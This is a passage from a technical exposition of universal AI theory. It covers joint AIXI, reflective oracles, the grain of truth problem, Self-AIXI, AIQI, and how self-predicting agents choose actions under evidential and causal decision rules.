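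It follows that env(M) does not dominate ξ. The product for ξ stays above c, so env(M) cannot stay above any fixed positive fraction of it. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate env(M) either, since learning from actions should sometimes improve predictions. If they are right, each predictor can be arbitrarily worse than the other on some histories.

The failure is milder than it sounds, because someone who always guesses the likelier bit would eventually stop making mistakes. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit stays above some positive constant, and their proof about rescaled probabilities implies that the probability of the wrong bit goes to zero. M's predictions are wrong about whether another reward will arrive at all.

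### Rescaling the missing probability

This suggests rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1, a step known as normalisation. If the correct reward has probability 0.3, the wrong one has 0.001 and the rest is missing, rescaling raises the correct reward's probability to 0.997. Most results about universal prediction hold with or without normalisation, but here learning succeeds only with it.

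Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalised M learns any computable rule f that correctly predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence. Given the sequence so far, f either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction, and its predictions are always correct for the actual sequence. The probability that normalised M assigns to the predicted bits tends to 1, however an adversary chooses the others.

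The proof compares programs that print the actual past followed by the wrong bit with programs that continue correctly. Anyone running a program of the first kind can use f to detect the wrong bit and stop there, so the program specifies a finite string x and where it ends. The programs that specify x and its end have a total weight of about 2^(−K(x)), and flipping the last bit of x changes this weight by at most a constant factor.

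However, M(x) also includes programs that print x and then continue printing. For example, one short program prints zeros forever and contributes the same amount to M for every string of zeros, while a program that specifies where the string ends must also encode the number of zeros. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky had shown, in a private communication, that the share of M(x) from programs that specify the end tends to zero as x grows along any infinite sequence. The wrong bit's probability therefore tends to zero relative to the correct bit's.

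Wyeth and Hutter use this theorem to show that the environment obtained from normalised M learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts. The rule f runs the approximation of the deterministic environment's probabilities until the lower bound for one percept exceeds 1/2. Because the environment is deterministic, that percept must be the next one.

The theorem doesn't cover random environments, such as a button that gives a reward with probability 0.7. Lattimore and colleagues left this case open, and Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to it. The theorem also gives no bound on learning speed. AIXI's mixture loses only about K(ν) bits in total while learning a deterministic environment ν, but nobody has proved a similar limit for normalised M.

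### Converting each hypothesis first

Joint AIXI averages the history distributions and then converts the average into an environment. Wyeth and Hutter also consider the opposite order, which converts each λᵢ into an environment and then averages:

Σᵢ wᵢ env(λᵢ)(e₁…eₜ‖a₁…aₜ)

In this mixture, only percepts change the weights. If the copying and inverting universes are the only hypotheses, playing 1 leaves each with weight 1/2, so percept 1 has probability 0.5 instead of 0.9.

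The alternative mixture dominates ξ because it contains ξ with a positive weight. Combining ξ with a policy that chooses each action by a fair coin toss gives a lower semicomputable history distribution. This distribution is therefore on the list, and applying env to it gives back ξ. As a result, the mixture learns the copying environment under any sequence of actions, without normalisation, and keeps AIXI's guarantees for random environments along the histories the agent experiences.

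The mixture also dominates env(M), because M is on its own list. It therefore includes evidential reasoning as one hypothesis among many. Wyeth and Hutter describe the mixture as giving some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory, while updating those weights by causal standards.

A small version has three equally weighted hypotheses: the copying universe, the inverting universe and the half-and-half average of the two. After the agent plays 1, they assign percept 1 probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.9 respectively, so the overall prediction is about 0.63. The average's weight then rises from 0.33 to 0.47 if the percept is 1, and falls to 0.09 if it is 0. The average is the evidential hypothesis, and it gains weight only by predicting percepts, not by predicting the agent's actions.

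The agent in Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) updates its beliefs in the same way. It too mixes programs that generate complete histories and treats its own actions as interventions, never as evidence. It uses the programs' action probabilities to choose its actions, sampling a program according to the current weights and acting as that program would.

Ortega admits only programs whose step-by-step conditional probabilities can be approximated from below. This avoids the problem that converting a lower semicomputable history distribution may produce an environment outside AIXI's class, but it also leaves a smaller set of hypotheses. The set excludes M itself, because some of M's conditional probabilities can't be approximated from below, so the argument that keeps evidential reasoning as a hypothesis in Wyeth and Hutter's mixture does not apply here.

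### Would joint AIXI take the harmful actions?

Nobody has proved that joint AIXI itself would choose a sequence of actions that prevents it from learning. In Wyeth and Hutter's theorem, an adversary chooses the actions, and they say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Joint AIXI may avoid this failure in the copying environment. The harmful sequences must be incomputable, because M learns any history that a program can generate. An agent that eventually plays 1 every time, and so collects the full reward, produces a computable history. Joint AIXI could therefore fail in this way only by giving up reward infinitely often. This doesn't prove that it would settle on 1, and in other environments the best actions may be less simple.

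There is also no general guarantee. Meulemans and colleagues think that joint AIXI's policy is probably not lower semicomputable, in which case its own history may fall outside everything it considers possible. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) calls universal prediction over the joint sequence "a worse theory of intelligence" than AIXI for reasons like this, but argues that reflective oracles, which let programs predict one another, remove the problem.

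Wyeth and Hutter conclude that Hutter was justified in giving AIXI a separate mixture over environments, because it is difficult to prove anything about joint AIXI. That difficulty is a good reason to study AIXI, but it is not evidence that joint AIXI would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter's results follow easily from the work on selected bits, and they expect that further progress in algorithmic information theory could strengthen these results substantially.

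## How an agent can have accurate beliefs about its own policy

An agent that predicts its own actions will learn to predict them well if one of its hypotheses describes them correctly. Joint AIXI may have no such hypothesis, because its own choices may be too hard for any hypothesis in its class to compute.

A larger class of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem by itself, because acting optimally against the larger class is usually even harder. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. The difficulty also arises between agents. If two agents each run the other's program to predict its action, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

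### A grain of truth

An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the process that generates the history. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the idea in 1993 for players who learn about each other in repeated games. If all the players are Bayesian, each player's prior has to give positive weight to opponents who reason the same way. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

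Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains the policies that cooperate until a fixed step or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. It also contains the policy with no fixed step, which starts defecting only after the other player defects. A player who believes that the opponent follows one of these policies should cooperate until the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This best response is in the class for any prior over these policies.

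Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, makes the arrangement fail. A player who has defected against an opponent that might be playing tit-for-tat may do better by returning to cooperation, which none of the original policies ever does.

### Merging of opinions

A grain of truth is valuable because of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 and that Kalai and Lehrer applied to games. Let μ be the true history distribution and ρ the agent's beliefs. Suppose that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ρ, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 under μ, as the history h grows,

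sup |ρ(H|h) − μ(H|h)| → 0

where the supremum, the least upper bound, covers every event H about the future. A grain of truth guarantees absolute continuity, because ρ is then at least some fixed fraction of μ everywhere. The theorem doesn't require the world to repeat itself or the agent to revisit any situation.

The events H can concern the infinite future, so the result is stronger than accurate prediction of the next step. Suppose an agent always presses left, and starts with weight 0.01 on "always left" and 0.99 on "toss a fair coin each time". After ten presses, "always left" has weight 0.91, and after twenty it has 0.9999. The agent then assigns probability at least 0.9999 to pressing left forever.

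Suppose instead the agent believes it presses left with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. After twenty left presses, it expects another with probability 21/22, and this probability rises towards 1 as the left presses continue. But however many left presses it has seen, it gives probability zero to pressing left forever, because the value 1 has zero probability under its prior.

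### Accurate predictions and bad choices

The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own policy generates. Leike and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to show how weak this guarantee can be. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. In their example, the first player repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever, and the second always plays heads.

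The first player wins two rounds in three but could win every round by always playing heads. The second wins one round in three but could also win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's predictable move. Both can still be Bayesian agents whose priors contain a grain of truth. Neither knows the game, and each has a dogmatic prior under which it will probably never receive reward again if it departs from its current policy. Their predictions about what actually happens become accurate, but they never depart from their policies, so they never correct their false beliefs about what would happen if they did.

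Accurate self-prediction can make this gap harder to close. As an agent becomes sure that it will press left, its beliefs about the right button depend on hypotheses under which it might have pressed right, which it has had little chance to test. Wyeth considers an agent that reads its own source code and so becomes nearly certain of its decisions. A universal prior over histories gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the agent can still calculate what would follow an action it almost certainly won't take. He leaves open how these calculations behave as the action's probability gets very small.

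### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the main tool for giving an agent a grain of truth about itself. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

In the simplest version, each program T uses random bits and outputs 0 or 1, unless it runs forever. A query consists of the program, an input x and a threshold p, and it amounts to asking whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow two rules:

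- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1, meaning yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1−p, the answer is 0, meaning no.

When neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Neither rule applies when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and the same can be true when T sometimes runs forever.

The oracle's freedom to randomise prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1−q.

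If 1−q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then q would be 1 and the program would never output 1, contradicting the assumption. If 1−q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so its probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold, and the oracle is allowed to randomise. With a threshold of 0.7, the same argument gives q = 0.3, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

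### Why a consistent oracle exists

An oracle has to answer infinitely many queries about programs that depend on each other's answers. The proof that a consistent set of answers exists starts with any assignment of probabilities to the answers. This assignment determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers would have been correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning it is one of the correct assignments for the behaviour it produces.

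If q is below 1/2, the program that does the opposite outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected value of q is 1. If q is above 1/2, the corrected value is 0. At q = 1/2, every corrected value from 0 to 1 is allowed, so a graph of the corrected value against q has a vertical segment there that crosses the diagonal, where the two are equal. Without that segment, the graph would jump over the diagonal.

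Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this to maps that assign a set of points to each point. It requires the space of assignments to be compact and convex, each set of corrections to be convex and non-empty, and the map's graph to contain all its limit points. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) check these conditions and apply an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem to prove that reflective oracles also exist for programs with more than two possible outputs.

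The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never halts. When asked whether the probability of 1 is above p, the oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. In the definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, the answers switch at a single cutoff between those values. A cutoff of 0.4 in effect divides the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs.

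A program can find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and ten queries locate it to within a thousandth. The resulting probabilities always add up to 1, and every program that consults the oracle gets the same probabilities. This removes the need for ordinary normalisation, which joint AIXI needed to learn even deterministic environments.

### Approximating the oracle

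The existence proof gives no method for finding an oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means an algorithm can produce a series of guesses for each answer probability that converges to the right value, although the algorithm can't tell when a guess is close enough.

The algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it has a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It tests the table for contradictions by running each program involved for k steps, which takes finite time. If the table passes, the algorithm tries to extend it to the next query with finer rounding. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of tables never produces a contradiction. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the table at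 each stage eventually stops changing.

Although a reflective oracle seems able to predict what programs do, it can't decide which programs halt. If it could, a program could use that ability to compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle says yes to a question about the program itself. The program could then do the opposite of the oracle's answer without using randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong. Random answers prevent this paradox, in a sense, by hiding the information the program would need.

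### Putting the agent in its own class

The policies and environments that a program can compute with the help of one reflective oracle include every computable policy and every computable environment. This class includes a Bayesian agent's own policy only if it contains both the agent's predictions and its choices.

The predictions are a mixture over the class, and computing them requires dividing by the probability of the past, which can prevent approximation from below. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a self-referential program that approximates the numerator from below and gets the denominator by querying the oracle about its own earlier predictions. The query needs only the program's description, so the program doesn't have to simulate itself endlessly. The oracle then fills in any missing probability, and the result dominates every policy in the class.

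The agent's choices raise a different problem. A program can estimate two action values as precisely as it likes, but if they happen to be equal, no amount of precision will confirm it, and the program may go on comparing them forever. Leike and colleagues instead construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

(Q(h,a) − Q(h,b) + 1)/2

where Q is the optimal action value and a and b are the two actions. The agent asks whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes action a if the answer is yes. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65 and the agent always takes a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

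An optimal agent of this kind may therefore randomise when actions are tied. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it typically lies outside the class. If the agent broke ties by a fixed rule, the oracle's programs might not be able to represent its policy. Because the agent's policy is in the class and the oracle is limit computable, an algorithm can approximate the agent's action probabilities in the limit, which is impossible for AIXI.

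### What the 2025 paper adds

The 2016 paper focused on agents that don't know what game they are playing and explore by Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally in it for a while. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, say it did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a solution for Bayesian players who know the game, play it repeatedly and see each other's actions.

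If each player responds optimally to a dominant mixture over the others' policies, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This happens because each player maximises expected reward and the oracle breaks ties between actions, not because the players are trying to be unpredictable.

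The oracle class exists even though earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no such class could. John Nachbar showed that, in many repeated games, four reasonable-looking conditions on a class of policies can't all hold. The oracle class violates the condition that every random policy must have a deterministic counterpart that takes an action only if the random policy gives it at least some minimum probability. The class contains a policy that, at step t, consults the oracle about program number t and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore eventually takes an action that this policy would never take.

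The solution depends on all players using the same oracle, but many reflective oracles exist. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for independent players. They consider a single oracle sensible for one agent that predicts both itself and its environment. The environment need not consult the oracle, as long as some program with access to the oracle could produce the same percepts. The construction therefore supports accurate self-prediction better than accurate prediction among independent players.

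### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that has beliefs about its own policy and uses them to predict its behaviour, in place of AIXI's exhaustive planning. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of how programs such as MuZero, which plays board and video games, learn. These programs search through possible moves and then train a neural network to predict the moves that the search selected.

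Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. One is AIXI's environment mixture ξ, and the other is a mixture ζ over a class of policies:

ζ(a|h) = Σ ω(π|h) π(a|h), summed over every policy in the class

Actions change only the weights ω of policies, and percepts change only the weights of environments, so part 4 of the dualistic assumption still holds. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI has to learn from experience what its own policy is.

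The merging theorem applies to both mixtures. If the true environment is in ξ's class, ξ comes to predict percepts correctly along the agent's history. Swapping the roles of policy and environment shows that ζ comes to predict actions correctly if the agent's policy is in ζ's class. But Self-AIXI's policy depends on ζ, which depends on that class. If the class consists of all computable policies, computing ζ is harder than computing any policy in the class, and there is no reason to expect the agent's policy to be in it.

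Catt and colleagues acknowledge that their results require the agent's policy to be in the class. They observe that one can add the mixture ξ to its own class without changing its predictions, and suggest similar reasoning for policies. But adding a policy to the class changes ζ, which Self-AIXI uses to choose its actions, so one would have to show that the added policy is still the agent's policy. They leave the choice of policy classes to future work.

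Wyeth considers the lack of an example one of the paper's serious gaps. He and his co-authors filled this gap in their 2025 paper by proving that, with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class over which ζ is a mixture, so Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself. Whether it also acts well depends on a further condition about actions it doesn't take.

### Separate and joint beliefs compared

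Self-AIXI models its policy and environment separately, while joint AIXI models them with a single distribution. Wyeth observes that with a reflective oracle, the two approaches assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor.

Let ρ be a universal mixture over all history distributions that programs with the oracle can compute, and let ξ^ζ be the history distribution that combines Self-AIXI's two mixtures. The derivation has three steps:

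1. One program can use ζ to generate actions and ξ to generate percepts. The history distribution ξ^ζ is therefore among the hypotheses in ρ, so ρ(h) ≥ c₁ ξ^ζ(h) for some constant c₁ > 0.
2. The conditional probabilities ρ(e|h,a) form an environment that the oracle's programs can compute, and the probabilities ρ(a|h) form such a policy. The mixture ξ includes the first with some weight c₂, and ζ includes the second with some weight c₃.
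3. Multiplying the environment's and the policy's shares along the history gives ξ^ζ(h) ≥ c₂c₃ ρ(h).

Together, the two inequalities keep the ratio of ρ to ξ^ζ between c₁ and 1/(c₂c₃), so the two predictors' total log losses differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

The second step fails for ordinary universal prediction, where the conditional probabilities of a distribution in the class can fall outside the class. A reflective oracle makes conditional probabilities available to every program, so a theorist can split a distribution into conditional probabilities and recombine them without leaving the class.

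An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore come to treat its actions as evidence, because ξ includes an environment that predicts percepts this way. An agent that starts with joint beliefs can also learn that its policy and its environment are independent. Wyeth concludes that the choice between separate and joint beliefs is an inductive bias, a difference in what the agent finds plausible at the start.

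The bias can still affect what an agent does. A constant factor limits the total disagreement over a history but allows a large disagreement at a particular step, such as the first. The two agents may also disagree indefinitely about an action that neither ever takes. Their predictions must approach the same values only on histories they actually produce, and only with a grain of truth. The choice of formalism therefore mostly affects how the agent behaves when it has little relevant experience.

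### Universes that favour similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues define the agent's beliefs directly over universes, which can also include other agents and how they learn. They consider this a useful theoretical model of current AI agents based on foundation models, because foundation models also predict actions and percepts jointly.

In much of their work, they assume a grain of truth and study how agents would behave under that assumption. They then construct agents for which it holds. The hypothesis class includes all computable universes, with more weight on simpler ones. Like Wyeth, they use reflective oracles so that universes can contain agents that reason about those universes. They also introduce their own construction, roughly between reflective-oracle induction and logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted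 them.

A simplicity prior over universes links the agent's policy to its environment even if nobody designs it to. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the two always have positive mutual information, so learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other. This is because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with unrelated agents. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as when two AI systems start from the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem.

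For example, suppose the agent and another player each run one of 1,024 programs, so specifying a program takes ten bits. A description of the pair begins with one bit that indicates whether the players are copies. If they are, ten more bits specify both programs; otherwise, twenty more are needed. Each additional bit halves the description's weight, as in AIXI's prior.

Once the agent knows its own program, the one description in which the other player is a copy has weight 2^(−11). The 1,024 descriptions that specify the other player's program separately have weight 2^(−21) each, which also adds up to 2^(−11). The agent therefore assigns a probability of about 1/2 to the other player running the same program. With independent priors over the two programs, that probability would be 1/1,024.

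The size of this effect in practice depends on how much of the agents' programs a short description can share, and on the description language. The mutual information could also be positive but too small to matter. A simplicity prior makes it plausible to an agent that its opponent is similar, even when it isn't, so an agent that meets an unrelated opponent may start with worse predictions than one with independent beliefs. If the agent's prior has a grain of truth, experience corrects the predictions that the agent gets to test. But in a single meeting with another player, the agent has no earlier experience of that player and has to choose using its prior.

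## Choosing actions while predicting one's own future actions

An agent that predicts its own actions can choose its next action by planning its later ones, as AIXI does, or by relying on its predictions of what it will do later. It also has to decide whether to treat an action it is considering as evidence about the world.

### Planning later actions or predicting them

Let ρ be the agent's mixture over universes. It assigns probabilities ρ(e|h,a) to the next percept and ρ(a|h) to the agent's own next action. The action probabilities are the agent's self-model. A full planner ignores the self-model and applies AIXI's planning formula to the percept probabilities, so it assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting policy an embedded best response.

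A one-step chooser selects only its current action and predicts the rest:

Q(h,a) = Σₑ ρ(e|h,a) ( (1−γ)r + γV(hae) )

V(h) = Σₐ ρ(a|h) Q(h,a)

It then takes the action with the highest Q(h,a). This rule isn't short-sighted, because V includes all later reward. Self-AIXI follows the same rule with its separate mixtures ξ and ζ in place of ρ.

Catt and colleagues prefer one-step choice because the values of the agent's current policy are usually easier to estimate than those of the best possible policy. They compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two. Wyeth prefers one-step choice because the agent doesn't have to assume it will control all its future actions.

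Optimizing only the current action can be enough for optimal behavior if the agent's self-model is accurate after every history. V(h) is then the value of the agent's real policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q. So V(h) = maxₐ Q(h,a), which is the Bellman equation for an optimal policy. The self-model must be accurate even after histories the agent never reaches.

Meulemans and colleagues also define intermediate agents that choose the next k actions and predict the rest. If the self-model learns to predict these k-step plans, planning another k steps on top of its predictions amounts to planning 2k steps, and so on.

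### Sink or swim

Wyeth gives an example of how one-step choice can fail. An agent on one island wants to get to another, but would much rather stay than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0, with no discounting.

A full planner assumes it will choose to swim, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. A one-step chooser predicts that it will swim with probability s, so it values jumping at s and jumps only if s is above 0.5.

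If s is 0.3, the one-step chooser stays. Had it jumped, it would have swum, because in the water it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking. Its self-model might consist of two hypotheses, "I stay, but would swim if I jumped", with weight 0.3, and "I stay, but would sink if I jumped", with weight 0.7. If both give jumping the same tiny probability, staying is no evidence for one over the other, so the weights never change, however often the agent faces the choice. The agent therefore never crosses, even though its self-model has a grain of truth and predicts its behaviour almost perfectly.

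Planning slightly further ahead may not be enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the crossing takes three strokes and the agent expects to make each one with probability 0.7. If it chooses only the jump and predicts all three strokes, it values jumping at 0.7³, or about 0.34, and stays. If it chooses the jump and the first stroke, the value rises to 0.49, but it still stays. It jumps only if it plans at least three actions ahead, which raises the value to at least 0.7.

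Full planning isn't always right either. If a cramp would make the agent sink with probability 0.7 whatever it chose, then 0.3 would be an accurate estimate and staying would be the better choice. Wyeth sees this as a trade-off, because an agent built to assume it will carry out its plans can't account for possible interference with them.

### Assumptions about actions not taken

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The proof needs a condition that excludes cases like sink or swim. Let Δ(h) be the shortfall after history h, meaning the optimal value in ξ minus the value of the behaviour that the agent predicts for itself. The agent is "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on,

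E[ maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e|h,a) Δ(hae) ] ≤ (1+α) E[ Δ(hae) ], for some α with 1+α < 1/γ

The left side is the expected shortfall after whichever action makes it largest. The right side uses the action the agent actually takes. Under this condition, the agent's predicted behaviour can't be much worse after other actions than after the one it takes.

As the self-model improves, the amount by which the best single action beats the predicted behaviour eventually falls below any positive β. The expected shortfall at one step is then less than β plus γ(1+α) times the expected shortfall at the next. Since γ(1+α) is less than 1, applying this inequality repeatedly bounds the shortfall by β/(1−γ(1+α)). With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 0.018.

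Sink or swim violates the condition. If staying fixes the outcome, the shortfall after staying is 0. After jumping it is 0.7, because the agent could get 1 but predicts only 0.3. The condition would require 0.7 to be at most (1+α) times 0, which is false for every α. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

Wyeth objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his view, the condition covertly tells the agent that it would swim if it jumped, although it has never jumped. Logically, this is slightly too strong, because the condition allows a large shortfall as long as the shortfall is about equally large after every action. But the condition doesn't explain how the agent in sink or swim could come to trust itself in a situation it avoids, which is what needs explaining. It simply excludes agents that lack this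 trust.

Meulemans and colleagues also need additional assumptions about the mixture ρ to prove that their k-step planners converge to full planning. The three-stroke crossing shows why a fixed amount of lookahead can't replace such assumptions.

### A broken theorem about self-trust

Wyeth proposed a more transparent assumption, which is that the agent is nearly certain what kind of agent it is. Let μ be a deterministic environment and π the policy of a one-step chooser with beliefs ρ. His theorem claimed that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if

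ρ(h) ≥ (1−δ) μ^π(h) for every history h,

then π's value in μ is within ε of the optimum. In other words, an agent that is almost certain it is a one-step chooser in μ would act almost optimally there. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and says he doesn't think it is true as stated.

He finds the gap in the first lemma, which was meant to show that the agent never badly underestimates its options. The proof expands the value of the agent's policy into a series of maximums over later actions, as in AIXI's formula. This would be correct if the agent always took the action with the highest true value. But the agent chooses using its own estimates, which can be too low for actions it wouldn't take.

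A version of sink or swim shows how serious this is. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to the true hypothesis, that it stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water, and 0.01 to a universe in which it jumps and almost certainly sinks. When the agent evaluates jumping, it conditions on having jumped, which eliminates the true hypothesis and leaves only the universe in which it sinks. Jumping therefore looks almost worthless, and the agent stays, just as the true hypothesis predicts. It gets 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get by jumping, and the same would happen if the true hypothesis had weight 0.999999.

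Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair the theorem. An agent acts optimally if its self-model is exactly right after every history. The difficulty is showing that it also acts optimally if its self-model is only nearly right, and only on the histories it reaches.

### Actions with almost no probability

If ρ assigns probability zero to an action, the percept probabilities after that action are undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action some probability, even though the agent's real policy is deterministic. Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every history has positive probability. Adding one universe in which all actions and percepts are uniformly random satisfies this requirement.

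These requirements prevent division by zero but don't guarantee sensible answers. If the agent takes a certain action only in the random universe, it will evaluate that action as though everything after it were random.

The same thing happens less obviously with small probabilities. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 0.999 and assigns an action a probability of one in a million, while a false hypothesis has weight 0.001 and assigns the same action a probability of 0.5. Conditioning on the action reduces the true hypothesis's weight to about 0.002. The agent then judges the action almost entirely by a hypothesis it had considered very unlikely. A causal reasoner would keep the true hypothesis's weight at 0.999. Self-AIXI's separate beliefs likewise prevent an unexpected action from changing its beliefs about the environment, but the action can still change its predictions of its own future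 actions.

An agent can reduce the problem by occasionally acting at random. If the true hypothesis assigns the action a probability of 0.05 instead of one in a million, its weight after the action is about 0.99. Random actions also let the agent test its beliefs about itself.

### Predicting returns directly

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes Universal AI with Q-induction (AIQI), an agent that models neither its environment nor its policy. AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. Its hypotheses are return-predictors, which take a history and an action and give a probability for each level. With probability 1−τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise, it explores by picking an action uniformly at random. Returns depend on both the environment and the agent's later behaviour,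 so a return-predictor accounts for both without separating them.

If H is 10, the agent doesn't know the return from its last step until nine steps later, so a record of returns at every step would always be missing the latest entries. AIQI instead uses a record that includes returns only at every Nth step, counting back from the present. N is at least H, so all the returns in this record are known. AIQI keeps N separate mixtures of return-predictors, one for each position in the N-step cycle.

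Kim and Lee make a grain-of-truth assumption that each mixture includes the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, even though that policy depends on the mixtures. A reflective oracle can provide such mixtures if its programs can also compute the environment. Kim and Lee then prove that, for any ε > 0 and suitable settings, the value of AIQI's policy eventually stays within ε of the optimum with probability 1.

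This theorem needs no condition like "sensible off-policy". With two actions, exploration gives every sequence of n actions a probability of at least (τ/2)ⁿ. Predictions that become accurate along the agent's actual history must therefore also become accurate for short action sequences that depart from it, and discounting makes later events less important. Kim and Lee show that the same argument works for Self-AIXI if it also explores.

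The guarantee does not cover speed. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires τ of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 levels of return, H = 66 and N of at least 104. The proof must cover detours of about 38 steps, and the minimum probability that exploration guarantees for any particular detour is less than 10⁻¹²⁵.

Exploration can also be fatal. In sink or swim, AIQI would eventually jump by chance, swim, and learn that it can trust itself. But an agent that keeps exploring at the edge of a cliff will eventually step off. The optimality standard doesn't penalize this, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the history the agent has reached, and after a fatal fall all policies are equally bad. Catt and colleagues avoid stricter standards, and note that agents that meet them also die with certainty.

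Another limitation is that AIQI learns the values of actions under whatever policy produced its data. Suppose it learns from the records of a swimmer who jumped often but sank nine times in ten. It would value jumping at 0.1 and stay on the island. AIXI would learn from the same records that swimming works, and would jump. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where another policy could learn to act optimally from the same data.

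### Supposing an action or supposing a policy

An agent that plans its later actions can treat its next action as evidence, its whole plan as evidence, or neither. Everitt and colleagues define a rule for each case. In their model μ, a hidden state s, which the agent can't observe, may influence both its actions and its percepts. Each rule evaluates action a by

V(h,a) = Σₑ P(e) ( u(e) + V(hae,a′) )

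where u(e) is the utility of percept e and a′ is the action the agent plans to take next. The sum ends at the agent's finite lifetime. The rules differ only in the probability P(e) of the next percept:

- Action-evidential: μ(e|h,a) = Σₛ μ(s|h,a) μ(e|s,h,a)
- Policy-evidential: μ(e|h,a,π) = Σₛ μ(s|h,a,π) μ(e|s,h,a,π)
- Causal: μ(e|h,do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s|h) μ(e|s,h,a)

Here π is the agent's plan for all later steps. The action-evidential agent conditions its beliefs about the hidden state on its history and the action it is considering. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on π, while the causal agent conditions only on its history. All three treat past actions as evidence.

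Suppose half of all people have a weak heart. People with strong hearts go running with probability 0.8, and those with weak hearts with probability 0.2. An agent will have a heart test today and plans to run tomorrow whatever the result, because it enjoys running. For 0.3, it can buy insurance that pays 1 if the test finds a weak heart. Buying insurance is not evidence about whether its heart is weak. The action-evidential and causal agents both assign probability 0.5 to a payout, so they buy the insurance. The policy-evidential agent treats tomorrow's run as evidence of a strong heart and lowers this probability to 0.2, so it does not buy the insurance.

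Everitt and colleagues use a similar example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. A policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, so it concludes that it is probably healthy and doesn't see a doctor. An action-evidential agent sees a doctor, because it draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten.

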